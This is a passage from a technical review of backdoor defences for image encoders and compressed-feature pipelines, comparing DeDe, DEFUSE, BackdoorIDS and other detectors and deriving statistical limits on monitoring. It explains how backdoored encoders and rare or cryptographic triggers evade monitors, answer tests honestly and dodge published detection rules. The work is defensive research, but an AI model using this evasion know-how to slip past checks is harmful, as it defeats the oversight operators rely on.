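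Features alone carry too little detail to rebuild a picture well, so the decoder also receives a few small patches of the original. In training, the monitor typically hides 90% of the picture. In use it hides 99%, which forces the decoder to depend more on the features. The suspicion score is the squared error

ℓ(x) = ‖x − h(g(x), visible patches of x)‖²

where h is the decoder, and the monitor raises an alarm when ℓ(x) exceeds 1.5 times the average error in training. The defender needs no labels and no knowledge of the trigger, only a supply of pictures, which may come from a different source than the encoder's own training data. Training on 50,000 pictures took a little over an hour on one graphics processor.

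Half of the test pictures carried triggers. Against BadEncoder, DeDe flagged 93.1% of the triggered pictures and wrongly flagged 6.9% of the clean ones. For DRUPE, a later attack that makes triggered features blend in with ordinary ones, the figures were 97.6% and 2.4%. DeDe's weakest result was against BadCLIP, an attack on CLIP with a specially optimised trigger, with 85.0% and 14.9%. When the decoder learned from an unrelated picture collection instead, the BadCLIP figures worsened to 72.1% and 27.9%.

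In all five main tests, the share of triggered pictures that DeDe missed was within a tenth of a percentage point of the share of clean pictures it wrongly flagged. The 1.5 rule is unlikely to produce such close matches by chance. They suggest that the threshold was chosen using knowledge of which pictures carried triggers, which an operator does not have.

Real traffic will also contain far fewer triggers. Hou and colleagues repeated the BadEncoder test with triggers on 1% of 10,000 pictures, and the detection and false-alarm rates barely changed, at 92.0% and 8.3%. That is about 92 correct alarms and 820 false ones, so about one alarm in ten would be correct.

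Other groups have had less success with DeDe. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *DEFUSE*, tested it on seven attacks and found that between 51% and 74% of its alarms were correct, compared with about 50% for guessing. They attribute this to image size, because their images were 224 pixels across and larger images are harder to reconstruct. But Hou and colleagues also used images of that size in their own CLIP tests, so size may not be the whole explanation.

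The visible patches are another weakness, because if they show enough of the scene, the decoder can rebuild the picture without relying much on the corrupted features. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this by shrinking the trigger on traffic-sign pictures 32 pixels across. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random triggered picture gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With a trigger four pixels wide, the attack still succeeded 96% of the time, but DeDe's AUC fell to 0.82.

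DEFUSE, their own method, does without the patches and gives up on matching pixels. It starts from Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator that normally draws pictures from written descriptions. Chen and colleagues retrained part of the generator to draw from the suspect encoder's features instead. The new picture will not match the original in pose or background, but if the encoder is behaving normally it should show the same kind of thing. A trusted reference encoder φ, by default Meta's DINOv2, then compares the two:

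s(x) = cos( φ(x), φ(G(g(x))) )

G is the generator, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The monitor raises an alarm when s(x) falls below a threshold, 0.1 by default. In the CLIP experiments the attacker's target was a banana, so for a triggered picture of a dog, the generator would tend to produce a banana or nothing recognisable.

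Across the seven attacks, DEFUSE detected between 75.5% and 98.0% of triggered images, and between 77.0% and 92.3% of its alarms were correct. The scores of the weakest rival methods suggest that half of the test images carried triggers. If so, DEFUSE wrongly flagged roughly 8% to 23% of clean images. A generator trained on everyday photographs also worked on specialised images. DEFUSE detected 97% of triggered skin-lesion images with 8% false alarms, and 87% of triggered chest X-rays with 17% false alarms.

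Performance fell when triggers were rare. In a test where 1% of the data had triggers and each method could discard at most 10%, DEFUSE found 92.6% of the triggered pictures for one attack on CLIP but only 39.4% for BadEncoder, whose attack success rate did not fall. Training another classifier on the flagged pictures and 10,000 clean ones raised detection above 99% for all four attacks in the test. This approach suits a defender cleaning a stored dataset more than one who has to judge each picture as it arrives.

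Chen and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the whole system and alters triggered pictures so that the regenerated picture resembles the original. The AUC dropped to 0.78 in a small trial, and adding random noise to each picture before the check raised it to 0.90. Contaminated training data did little harm, even when it included 30,000 malicious pictures, about 3.3% of the total. The best threshold varied between datasets, so an operator would have to calibrate it on their own pictures. Crowded or ambiguous scenes regenerated less well than pictures of a single clear object.

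The factory's pictures do show a single clear object, but DEFUSE compares the kinds of object shown, and sound and cracked gears are the same kind. If a backdoor gave cracked gears the features of sound ones, the generator might still draw a gear, and φ might give the input and the generated picture similar enough features to pass the check. A backdoor whose target is a different kind of object, such as a banana, is a much easier test. If the component is a codec, z is already a picture, so the factory can skip the generator and compare φ(x) with φ(z) directly. That would add a second check alongside the classifier, but it would still miss small defects unless φ had been trained to detect them.

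### Agreement with independently trained encoders

A defender who trusts a reference encoder may not need to regenerate the picture. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with the one behind DEFUSE, compares the suspect encoder's features with those of reference encoders for the same picture. The method is called the Platonic Representation Defense, after the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that large encoders trained by different people on different data come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways. If two such encoders agree on ordinary pictures, a sharp disagreement on one picture is evidence of tampering.

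Features from two encoders can't be compared directly, because they may have different lengths and their numbers mean different things. Chen and colleagues train a small network to score how well the features match. For each clean picture, the network receives a matched set, made up of the suspect encoder's features s and the reference encoders' features r, and several mismatched sets, in which some of the features come from other pictures. It learns to give matched sets a low score, called the energy, and mismatched sets a high one. Training requires no labels or triggered pictures. At runtime, an input with a high energy E(s, r) is flagged.

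A theorem explains when this should work. The ideal energy measures how surprising the suspect's features are, given the references':

E*(s, r) = −log p(s | r) + ψ(r)

The term ψ(r) depends only on the references. It has the same average over matched and mismatched sets, so it cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. For matched sets, what remains is the conditional entropy H(S | R), the uncertainty left about the suspect's features once the references' are known. For mismatched sets, it is the full uncertainty H(S) plus a KL divergence between two distributions. The difference H(S) − H(S | R) is by definition the mutual information I(S; R), the amount that one set of features tells about the other. So

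average E* (mismatched) − average E* (matched) = I(S; R) + average KL( P(S) ‖ P(S | R) ) ≥ I(S; R)

because a KL divergence is never negative. The more the encoders have in common, the wider the gap that the monitor can use.

A gap between averages does not settle what happens on a single picture, since scores vary. Chen and colleagues' second proposition deals with this. Let γ be the gap that the trained network achieves, and let κ describe how widely scores spread around their averages, on the assumption that extreme scores are at least as rare as they would be under a bell curve of that width. With the threshold halfway between the averages, the chance of missing a mismatch and the chance of a false alarm are each at most

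exp(−γ² / 8κ²)

If the gap is four times the spread, the bound is 13.5%. At six times it is 1.1%.

Both propositions concern random mismatches, in which the suspect's features come from another picture chosen at random. With a backdoor, the attacker picks the target. If the target is close to the truth, as a sound gear is to a cracked one, the features may fit the references nearly as well as honest features would. The theorem gives no guarantee for that case. Two encoders can have high mutual information because both distinguish gears from bananas, even if neither captures cracks.

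On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Chen and colleagues tested seven backdoor attacks on image-only encoders, using DINOv2 and the image half of Google's SigLIP2 as references. The AUC averaged 0.94 and ranged from 0.84 to 1.00. It averaged 0.95 for two attacks on CLIP and 0.76 for adversarial examples. At an AUC of 0.94, a monitor that allowed 1% false alarms would catch only about 45% of triggered pictures if the scores of clean and triggered pictures followed two bell curves of equal width.

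The same team trained a second version of the network to repair suspicious features by moving them towards what the references imply. This reduced the average attack success rate for the seven backdoors from 99.18% to 3.43% and raised accuracy on triggered pictures from 0.60% to 66.49%. Accuracy on clean pictures rose slightly, to 77.47%, possibly because the references add useful information.

The operator could instead replace the suspect encoder with DINOv2, which would remove the backdoor. The operator would then have to retrain every classifier that depends on the old features, and might lose accuracy if the supplier's encoder suits the task better. If neither is a serious obstacle, replacement looks simpler than running three encoders on every picture.

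The repair also depends on sound references. Chen and colleagues tested it with four references, some or all of which an attacker could corrupt. Corrupting SigLIP2 alone raised attack success to 25.7%, while corrupting any one of the other three left it at zero. Corrupting both SigLIP2 and DINOv2 raised it to 70.3%, and corrupting all four raised it to 100%. Two references from the same supplier, or trained on the same contaminated data, would give less protection than two independent ones.

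DeDe, DEFUSE and the Platonic Representation Defense all learn what is normal from the suspect encoder's own output. If the encoder had always swapped the features of good and defective parts, each method would learn the swap as normal and raise no alarm. An operator who relies on one of them still needs to test the encoder's accuracy on labelled images.

### Disturbing the input and watching the response

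A monitor that can send its own pictures to the component can also check for triggers without a trusted model. In many attacks, a picture containing the trigger gets nearly the same output however the rest of the picture is changed. STRIP (Gao et al., 2019) uses this to check inputs to classifiers. The monitor alters an input in many ways and measures how much the answers vary using their entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of category i. A normal picture of a dog soon stops looking like a dog, so the answers vary widely, while a triggered picture keeps getting the attacker's answer and its entropy stays unusually low.

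PatchProcessing, from 2023, adapts the idea to encoders. The monitor cuts the image into patches, removes or shuffles some of them, and counts how often the predicted label changes. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method works poorly on convolutional networks. It also needs predicted labels, which an encoder produces only with a classifier attached.

Their own method, BackdoorIDS, uses only the encoder's features. Huang and colleagues noticed that a backdoored encoder's internal attention settles almost entirely on the trigger and nearly ignores the rest of the picture. If a monitor covers the picture bit by bit, the features therefore hardly move at first. Once enough of the trigger is covered it stops working, attention returns to the real content, and the features jump. The features of a clean picture drift gradually. The procedure looks for the jump:

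1. Divide the picture into a grid of 16 by 16, which gives 256 patches.
2. Mask the patches one at a time in random order and keep a copy of the picture after each step. Use only the first three quarters of the sequence, about 192 pictures, because clean pictures also change abruptly when almost nothing is left.
3. Run every copy through the encoder to get a sequence of embeddings.
4. Take the first five embeddings and average the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) over all ten pairs. Huang and colleagues call this average the local density, although a small value means that the embeddings are tightly packed.
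5. Multiply it by a scaling factor, 5 for the smaller encoders and 50 for large ones such as CLIP, to get a radius.
6. Group all the embeddings with DBSCAN, a standard clustering method. It joins embeddings that have enough neighbours within the radius, and does not need to know the number of groups in advance.
7. If everything falls into one group, pass the picture. If there is more than one, raise an alarm.

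An example with invented numbers shows why the radius adapts to each picture. A small encoder has a scaling factor of 5, and the first five embeddings of a triggered picture are 0.001 apart on average, so the radius is 0.005. The embeddings stay close together for 70 steps, until a mask covers a decisive piece of the trigger and the next embedding lands 0.30 away. Later embeddings move in steps of about 0.002, so DBSCAN connects them to each other but not to the embeddings before the gap. It finds two groups, and the monitor raises an alarm.

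Masking affects a clean picture from the start. Suppose its first five embeddings are 0.01 apart on average, which gives a radius of 0.05, and each later embedding is at most 0.01 from the one before. Each embedding is then within the radius of the previous one, so they all form one group, even if the last is far from the first, and the picture passes.

Huang and colleagues compared three methods on test sets in which 5% of the pictures had triggers. BadVision is Liu and Zhang's attack on the vision encoders of multimodal models. Each table cell gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate.

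| Attack and encoder | PatchProcessing | DeDe | BackdoorIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, small convolutional | 84.3% / 22.7% | 89.0% / 18.5% | 95.8% / 17.4% |
| DRUPE, small convolutional | 74.7% / 25.1% | 69.9% / 20.9% | 82.8% / 19.2% |
| BadCLIP, convolutional CLIP | 63.1% / 31.8% | 70.2% / 25.3% | 93.1% / 28.4% |
| BadCLIP, transformer CLIP | 83.0% / 26.8% | 55.1% / 28.0% | 95.8% / 25.8% |
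| BadVision, LLaVA-1.5 | 41.0% / 27.5% | 7.0% / 29.7% | 97.0% / 23.8% |

BackdoorIDS had the highest detection rate in every row. In the BadVision test, DeDe flagged clean pictures four times as often as triggered ones, which is worse than random guessing. BackdoorIDS did somewhat better against DRUPE than its result suggests, because about half of the triggered pictures it missed did not activate the backdoor.

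False alarms are the main drawback. In the BadEncoder test, fewer than one alarm in four was genuine, although one picture in twenty had a trigger. At the same false-alarm rate, the factory would pull about 1,740 of every 10,000 clean pictures for inspection. When Huang and colleagues counted every flagged picture as a failure, clean accuracy fell from 79.1% to 65.7%, while attack success fell from 99.5% to 4.5%.

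An operator can reduce false alarms by accepting a lower detection rate. On the transformer version of CLIP, a coarser 8-by-8 grid lowered false alarms from 25.8% to 6.7% and detection from 95.8% to 86.4%. The check uses 192 copies of each picture, but a graphics processor can handle them together, which reduces the delay. The check took about 0.03 seconds per picture on the smallest encoder and 3.2 seconds on LLaVA-1.5, about a third of the time that model took to answer.

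BackdoorIDS failed on the transformer CLIP when Huang and colleagues saved the pictures as JPEGs with a quality setting below 40, so a factory that compressed its archive of x this heavily to save disk space could lose the evidence it was keeping. The method can also miss very small triggers, because masking stops after three quarters of the patches and a trigger that fits inside one patch has a 25% chance of never being covered. All the triggers in the experiments were larger than one patch. The experiments also did not include faults like the ones Ji and colleagues planted, where the trigger is one patient's whole photograph and there is no separate pattern to mask. BackdoorIDS cannot detect a compromise that is always active, because there is no trigger for masking to switch off.

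### What each check has to see

All of these checks require x, so an operator whose camera sends only codes has to rely on weaker evidence. The checks differ in what else they require. In the table, "queries" means that the defender can send pictures of their choice through the component.

| Check | Raw inputs | Queries to the component | Auxiliary data | Reference encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
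| Direct comparison, f(x) and f(g(x)) | Yes | No, stored outputs are enough | A normal disagreement rate from a trusted codec | No, but f must be able to read x |
| Rescaling check in *Decamouflage* | Yes | A copy of the scaling function | Pictures for setting the threshold | No |
| DeDe | Yes | Yes, to train the decoder | Unlabelled pictures, 50,000 in the timed example | No |
| DEFUSE | Yes | Yes, to retrain the generator | Unlabelled pictures and a public image generator | Yes, one |
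| Platonic Representation Defense | Yes | Yes, to train the energy network | Clean unlabelled pictures | Yes, two by default |
| STRIP | Yes | Yes, many for each input, through to the classifier's answer | A small clean set | No |
| PatchProcessing | Yes | Yes, many for each input, through to the classifier's answer | A small clean set | No |
| BackdoorIDS | Yes | Yes, about 192 for each input | None | No |

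## What a monitor can learn when the component's inputs are hidden

Without an extra disk in its camera, the factory cannot run any check that needs x. Wang and colleagues pointed out this gap in a short discussion of defences in their 2019 paper.

### The argument from hidden inputs

With its unstated steps filled in, the reasoning of Wang and colleagues runs as follows:

1. An insider replaces the decoder in a system where a codec feeds a classifier.
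2. The operator could discover this by classifying both what enters the codec and what leaves it, and comparing the answers.
3. The comparison requires the codec's inputs.
4. In some systems the receiver cannot obtain those inputs, for example when a sensor network compresses its readings before sending them.

They conclude that watching both sides of the codec "might not be an applicable defence". This cautious conclusion covers only the two-sided comparison, not what an operator can learn from z and y alone or from later evidence. Whether the receiver can obtain the inputs also depends on the particular system's design, so an operator may be able to change it.

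### Systems whose receivers never hold the inputs

The sensor model that Wang and colleagues cite is *CBN-VAE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which compresses readings to reduce the energy the network uses for transmission. *Variational Autoencoders for Network Lifetime Enhancement in Wireless Sensors* places the encoder at the data source and the decoder at the destination. In both designs, the raw readings stay at the sensor because sending them would use too much power.

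In split inference, a device runs the first layers of a neural network and sends the resulting features to a server, which runs the rest. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) writes the device's part as z = f_c(x) and the server's as ŷ = f_s(z), which is the same structure as z = g(x) and y = f(z). *Towards Large Model Feature Coding* (2026) cites bandwidth savings and data privacy as reasons for sending compressed features. In the flood-response system of *FloodReasonBench* (2026), a small encoder on the embedded platform compresses the features again, and a remote decoder restores them before the remaining layers run. The method in *Task-Specific Audio Coding for Machines* (2025) sends only the index numbers of entries in a learned codebook.

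The operator may also be unable to examine the model's first layers, which run on the device. *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (2026) deals with systems in which nobody outside the supplier can read or retrain those layers.

In vertical federated learning, several organisations hold different data about the same people but cannot legally share it, so each converts its data into an embedding and sends only that. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that assesses applicants using embeddings from a health centre and a maker of wearable devices. The insurer has the classifier and the labels but never sees the heart rates or medical records. The wearables company owns and runs the component that produces its embeddings, so if it were dishonest, it could add a trigger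 to an embedding at any time without changing anyone's data.

A company that sends its own documents to an embedding service still has the input x, but a company that buys ready-made embeddings of somebody else's documents does not.

The operator cannot fully recover x from the features, because features do not determine every detail of a picture. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, train a generator to rebuild pictures from features, using only pairs of pictures and features from the network in question. They suggest that a person could check an alert by looking at the rebuilt picture. But the generator has to invent plausible details where the features do not determine them. If a compromised encoder has given a cat the features of a truck, the rebuilt picture will probably show a truck, and the person checking the alert will find nothing wrong.

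### How much evidence the outputs can contain

Let P be the distribution of z when the component is honest and Q its distribution when somebody has tampered with it. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event A:

TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never produce the same output. Any monitoring rule amounts to a set A of outputs that raise an alarm. If honesty and tampering are equally likely beforehand, the rule gives the wrong verdict with probability

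½[P(A) + 1 − Q(A)] = ½[1 − (Q(A) − P(A))]

Choosing A to maximize the gap gives the lowest error any rule can reach, ½[1 − TV(P, Q)]. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture Notes 27* present this result as Le Cam's lemma.

The classifier's answers add no evidence beyond the component's output z. Since y = f(z), an operator who has z and f can compute every answer y, so any alarm rule based on answers is also a rule based on z. The same holds for a picture rebuilt from z. Answers are still convenient to watch, because a label takes one of a few values while z may contain thousands of numbers.

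Now take a component that differs from an honest one only on a share p of inputs. If both receive the same n independent inputs, their outputs can differ only when at least one of those inputs carries the trigger. This limits the distance between the two lists of outputs:

TV over n inputs ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np

The simpler bound, np, is textbook material, and Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves the tighter one.

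If one picture in 100,000 carries the trigger and the factory handles 10,000 pictures a day, np is 0.1 after a day. The best possible monitor is then wrong at least 45% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. An error rate of 5% or less requires a distance of at least 0.9, which the tighter bound does not allow until about 230,000 pictures, or 23 days.

These figures depend on several assumptions:

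- The inputs are independent. An attacker who sends forty triggered parts through in one afternoon leaves a cluster that a monitor might notice.
- The component behaves exactly like an honest one on all other inputs. The compromised codec of Yu and colleagues did not, since its files were slightly smaller even without a trigger, but an operator would need an honest copy to recognise the difference.
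- The operator knows both P and Q precisely. Nobody does in practice, so real monitors perform worse.
- The operator has no evidence except z. Labels that arrive later are additional evidence, and so are the codes or their file sizes if they carry something that z does not.

An operator who has x is subject to the same upper bound of np but can come much closer to it, because comparison with a trusted codec reveals the first triggered picture. An operator who has only z may find the same picture ordinary, because the attacker has made a cracked gear look like one of the thousands of sound gears that pass every day.

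Suppose 2% of the factory's parts are faulty and the trigger makes a faulty part's output indistinguishable from a sound part's. The expected number of "faulty" labels falls from 200 a day to 199.9, but the daily count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14. Over D days the shortfall grows to 0.1D and the standard deviation to 14√D, so the shortfall takes 19,600 days, or about 54 years, to equal one standard deviation, even if the true fault rate stays constant throughout.

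*On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) gives bounds on how this distance grows with the number of inputs. If the distance is p for one input, then for n inputs it is at most np and at least of the order of √n·p, as long as these bounds stay below 1. A monitor may therefore need anywhere from roughly 1/p to roughly 1/p² inputs, or between 100,000 and 10 billion when p is 1 in 100,000. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) cites the same 1/p² rate for telling machine-written text from human text.

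The distance can even be zero. If the factory makes left-handed and right-handed brackets in equal numbers, and a compromised encoder gives each kind the features of the other, every input is affected but the distribution of z and the label counts stay the same. Monitoring z and y cannot reveal the swap, so someone has to compare the labels with the brackets.

### Faults that remain visible

**Later labels.** An always-active fault is easy to find once a few true labels arrive. Suppose the honest pipeline is right 95% of the time and the compromised one only 5%, about what the strongest malicious decoders of 2019 would cause. A single checked answer already gives the right verdict 95% of the time. With three, the operator can decide by majority, and the chance of a wrong verdict is

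3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

With five it is about 0.1%.

With the malicious decoder, an inspector can check the classifier without labels from outside. The rebuilt pictures still look right to a person, so an inspector who examines five of them on the server can see that the classifier has mislabelled them. This does not work if the component changes what the picture shows, or if z is a list of numbers.

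Smaller drops in accuracy take far more labels to detect. Telling 95% accuracy from 94%, with a 5% chance of error in either direction, takes about 5,600 labels. A trigger in one picture in 100,000 lowers accuracy by at most 0.001 percentage points, and detecting a drop of that size would take about five billion. True labels can also be slow to arrive. An insurer, for example, may wait years to learn whether an applicant was a bad risk. *LightSplit* (2026) describes a form of split learning in which the server handles only the middle layers and never receives the inputs, the labels or the final error. The client has all three, so it would have to do the checking.

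**Shifts in answers and features.** An operator can compare this week's label counts with those of a period when the system worked well. For features, a common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar outputs are within each period and between the two. If z and z′ come from the reference period, w and w′ come from the current one, and k is a similarity score between 0 and 1, then

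MMD² = E k(z, z′) + E k(w, w′) − 2 E k(z, w)

where E denotes an average over random pairs. The result is 0 when the distributions match. It can reveal a change in the features even when the mix of labels stays the same, and it needs no model of what an attack looks like.

This kind of monitoring is good at detecting when somebody has replaced an honest component with an always-active one. It misses tampering that began before the reference period, and innocent changes in the factory also trigger alarms.

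The effect of a rare trigger is too small to distinguish from sampling error. If a share p of outputs changes, the MMD is at most √2·p, or 0.000014 in the factory's case. The Carnegie Mellon notes give the MMD's sampling error as about 1/√n, which is 0.01 for a day's 10,000 pictures, or about 700 times the largest possible effect.

A monitor can look for individual outputs that lie far from the rest, rather than comparing whole distributions. Zhao and colleagues tested this on nine backdoor attacks against vertical federated learning. They scored embeddings by abnormal size and by distance from the usual distribution, which required no labels. The detection AUC was close to 1.0 for attacks that succeeded often, and about 0.6 to 0.7 for those that succeeded less than 20% of the time. Two of the attacks were still easy to detect even though they were designed to limit how far their embeddings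 could stray.

This is the most encouraging result for an operator who cannot see x, but it may not last. None of the nine attackers was trying to evade this score, and in *BadEncoder* the triggered features are almost the same as those of an ordinary picture of the target, so little about them stands out. False alarms are also a problem. A threshold that flags the most unusual 1% of honest outputs produces 100 false alarms a day at the factory, while a triggered picture arrives once in ten days, so there are about a thousand false alarms for each triggered picture.

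The operator can test the pipeline by putting a part of known condition in front of the camera and checking the label. The test covers the whole pipeline, including an encoder that nobody can inspect, and the operator knows the right answer without a copy of x. A few tests a day will reveal an always-active fault, including the swapped brackets. The operator should vary the tests and run them at unpredictable times, because a compromised component could learn to recognise a reference part that appears at the same time every day.

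Rare triggers mostly escape these tests, just as they escape acceptance tests. If a random test input activates the fault with probability ε, then to have a chance 1 − η of hitting it at least once, the operator needs about

m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε

tests, as Srivastava shows. For ε = 1 in 100,000 and a 95% chance, that is about 300,000 tests. Choosing them cleverly need not help. If the trigger set is sufficiently random, m tests hit it with probability at most mε, even when the tester picks each one after seeing all the earlier results.

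An attacker can also arrange for triggers to be much rarer in tests than in use. Srivastava illustrates the difference with a self-driving car tested almost entirely in dry weather and then sold to a driver in a snowy region. Cryptography can make some triggers practically impossible for a tester to find. In vertical federated learning, the dishonest party decides when to add the trigger, so it can answer test queries honestly.

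### Backdoor detection as a hypothesis test

Each of these methods works for only some faults. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024), Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues asked whether one detector could work against every backdoor. Their mathematics applies to a monitor that receives only outputs, although they did not study hidden inputs.

Pichler and colleagues study attacks on training data. A clean dataset consists of N independent samples from a distribution P₀. An attacker may replace a share γ of them with samples from another distribution P_b, so that the data come from P₁ = (1 − γ)P₀ + γP_b. The detector receives a model trained on the resulting data, along with M additional clean samples, and has to decide whether an attack took place. A fair coin toss determines whether there was one. The detector's risk is its probability of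 a wrong decision, which is ½ for a detector that always gives the same answer. Pichler and colleagues call a detector α-error if its risk is at most α for every allowed pair (P₀, P_b).

They then consider detectors with progressively more information:

| Detector | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Type 0 | The trained model and some clean samples |
| Type 1 | The training data and some clean samples |
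| Type 2 | The training data and the exact clean distribution P₀ |
| Type 3 | The training data, P₀ and the attacker's distribution P_b |

Whatever is impossible for one type is impossible for those above it in the table. Type 3 has the most information, and for it Pichler and colleagues derive

risk ≥ ½ − ½ TV(P₀ᴺ, P₁ᴺ) ≥ ½ − ½ γN · TV(P₀, P_b)

where P₀ᴺ and P₁ᴺ are the distributions of N samples together. With N outputs in place of N training samples and p in place of γ, this is the factory's bound again. A Type 2 detector then corresponds to an operator who knows exactly how honest outputs behave but not what the attacker will do.

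Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that if the data can take infinitely many values, no Type 2 detector can guarantee a risk below ½. For each detector, there is some clean distribution and some backdoor against which it does no better than guessing. This holds even though the attack must satisfy TV(P₀, P_b) ≥ 1 − β, which for small β means that the distributions of tampered and clean samples hardly overlap and should make detection easier.

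The proof works by hiding the attack among a huge number of possibilities. Let the clean data be spread evenly over K possible items. The attacker secretly picks a much shorter list of L items and draws the tampered samples from it. A defender with the list would spot the pattern at once. Without it, the only clue is that some items appear twice, and repeats are unlikely until the number of samples approaches √L. Until then the tampered data look just like clean data. For finite K, written |X| in the paper, the theorem gives a minimum sample size:

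N ≥ ½ log 2α + √( ¼(log 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) log(1/2α) )

The bound does not depend on M, the number of additional clean samples, so collecting more of them does not help. Pichler and colleagues evaluated the bound for several public datasets with α = 10% and β = 0.001.

| Dataset | Number of possible records | Minimum samples, N |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 256³⁰⁷² | 10³⁶⁹⁷ |
| MNIST digits | 256⁷⁸⁴ | 10⁹⁴² |
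| Heart Disease, a table of patient data | about 3 × 10¹³ | 10⁵ |
| Iris, a table of flower measurements | about 2 million | 10 |

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 photographs. A guarantee against every allowed attack is therefore out of the question for images, though possible for very small tables.

A second theorem shows when detection is possible. An α-error Type 2 detector exists whenever

α > 2|X| exp( −2Nγ²(1 − β)² / |X|² )

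The detector that achieves this counts how often each value occurs and raises an alarm when the counts are too far from P₀. With ten possible values, a tenth of the samples tampered with, β = 0.5 and α = 5%, about 120,000 samples are enough. This figure applies to an operator who monitors ten label categories, provided the attack changes the mix of labels that much, but not to one who monitors whole pictures.

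Between these extremes, success depends on what the defender can rule out. Pichler and colleagues connect the problem to out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising data that do not come from the usual source. They call it learnable if some algorithm approaches the best possible error as it receives more clean samples, at a rate that holds for all allowed pairs of distributions. They show in their third theorem that the task is learnable exactly when a Type 1 detector, given enough clean samples, can perform as close to a Type 3 detector as desired. If the defender can justify narrow assumptions about normal data and possible attacks, a detector can do almost as well without knowing the attack as it could with that knowledge.

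The impossibility result also applies to judging one input at a time, as a runtime monitor does. But it covers the worst case, where both the clean data and the attack can be as hard for the detector as possible, and real data such as pictures of gears are not spread evenly over every arrangement of pixels. Pichler and colleagues state that backdoor detection can work in specific scenarios. In a small example, they fixed a detector that examined the data along one direction, then designed a backdoor that left the data unchanged along that direction. Half of the 150 samples carried the backdoor, yet the detector's statistical test gave a p-value of 0.24, far too high to raise an alarm. If a monitor's rule is public, attackers can be expected to design around it in the same way. Pichler and colleagues also criticise published work on defences for rarely reporting false-alarm rates on clean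 models.

### Which premise a defender can change

The operator may not need x if the encoder is honest and only the decoder is malicious, as Wang and colleagues assume, because the codes that reach the server are then correct. The operator could train a second decoder, d′, offline by sending test pictures through the encoder and pairing each with its code. In production, the server would decode every code with both decoders and compare f(d(c)) with f(d′(c)). This approach looks practical, because Wang and colleagues trained a working decoder for an encoder whose parameters they could not read, and Perera and colleagues rebuilt pictures from the features of five different networks in a similar way. It would not detect the compromised encoder of Yu and colleagues, because both decoders would receive the same bad code.

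Other remedies depend on why the inputs are hidden. If sending all the originals would take too many resources, the sender can usually still send a few. A random 1% sample would expose an always-active fault within a day, even one that leaves the distribution of z unchanged. However, if one picture in 100,000 carries a trigger, the sample would include a triggered original only once every 1,000 days on average.

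Keeping originals at the source is more useful against rare triggers, because the operator can fetch a particular picture after something has gone wrong. If a customer returns a cracked gear, for example, an engineer can retrieve its original picture, trigger included, and compare the classifier's outputs on x and z. If customers return faulty parts within eight weeks, the camera needs room for 560,000 pictures, which may be more than a small sensor can store. The codec's supplier should not control this archive, since software that can tamper with a code can also tamper with a stored picture.

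Where the reason is privacy, the comparison can move to wherever x is. A device could run the classifier on the original itself and report only whether the two answers agree, if it has enough computing power and the operator is willing to hand over a copy of the classifier. In vertical federated learning, no single party has everything needed, but the insurer does receive several embeddings of the same person from different companies. Cho, Han and colleagues (2024), in *VFLIP*, use each of these to check the others. They train a network to predict one party's embedding from another's:

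s(j→i) = ‖ predicted hᵢ from hⱼ − actual hᵢ ‖

Here hᵢ is the embedding that party i sent. If the prediction error exceeds a threshold, party j in effect votes against party i. When more than half of the parties vote against an embedding, the server discards it and estimates a replacement from the remaining embeddings. The method assumes that fewer than half of the parties are dishonest.

Cho and colleagues report that this reduced the average attack success rate from 84.4% to 7.57%. Zhao and colleagues obtained much worse results on data that different organisations might hold in practice. On KUHAR, a dataset with 18 categories, the method cut average attack success from 20.48% to 6.18%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 62.81% to 0.31%. Only two parties contribute to KUHAR, so if one is dishonest, the vote has no honest majority. But accuracy also fell from 63.73% to 18.73% on a satellite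 dataset with 16 parties, so the small number of parties cannot fully explain the loss.

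## Inspecting a component before it is used

An operator who will never see a component's inputs in production may still be able to inspect the component before using it. The factory can test the codec on a bench for weeks before installing it and, if the contract allows, read its parameters. Inspection produces one verdict per component rather than one per picture, so it can tolerate a higher error rate. If a scanner wrongly flags one in fifty uncompromised components, the factory will occasionally question a supplier without cause. A runtime monitor with the same error rate would raise 200 false alarms a day.

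### Searching for the trigger

Random test pictures almost never contain a rare trigger, but a defender with white-box access can search for one directly. The defender uses the parameters to calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the system's answer, then starts from a random pattern and adjusts it step by step until the pattern forces a particular answer. Researchers call this trigger inversion.

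Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, applied the idea to image classifiers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls it one of the seminal defences against backdoors. The method assumes that pictures must be altered heavily before a clean classifier will label them all speed-limit signs, but that a small patch can be enough if the classifier has a backdoor for that label.

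For each category t, the method searches for a mask m and a pattern Δ. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the picture there:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Over a set of clean pictures, the search minimises

average loss( f(x′), t ) + λ‖m‖₁

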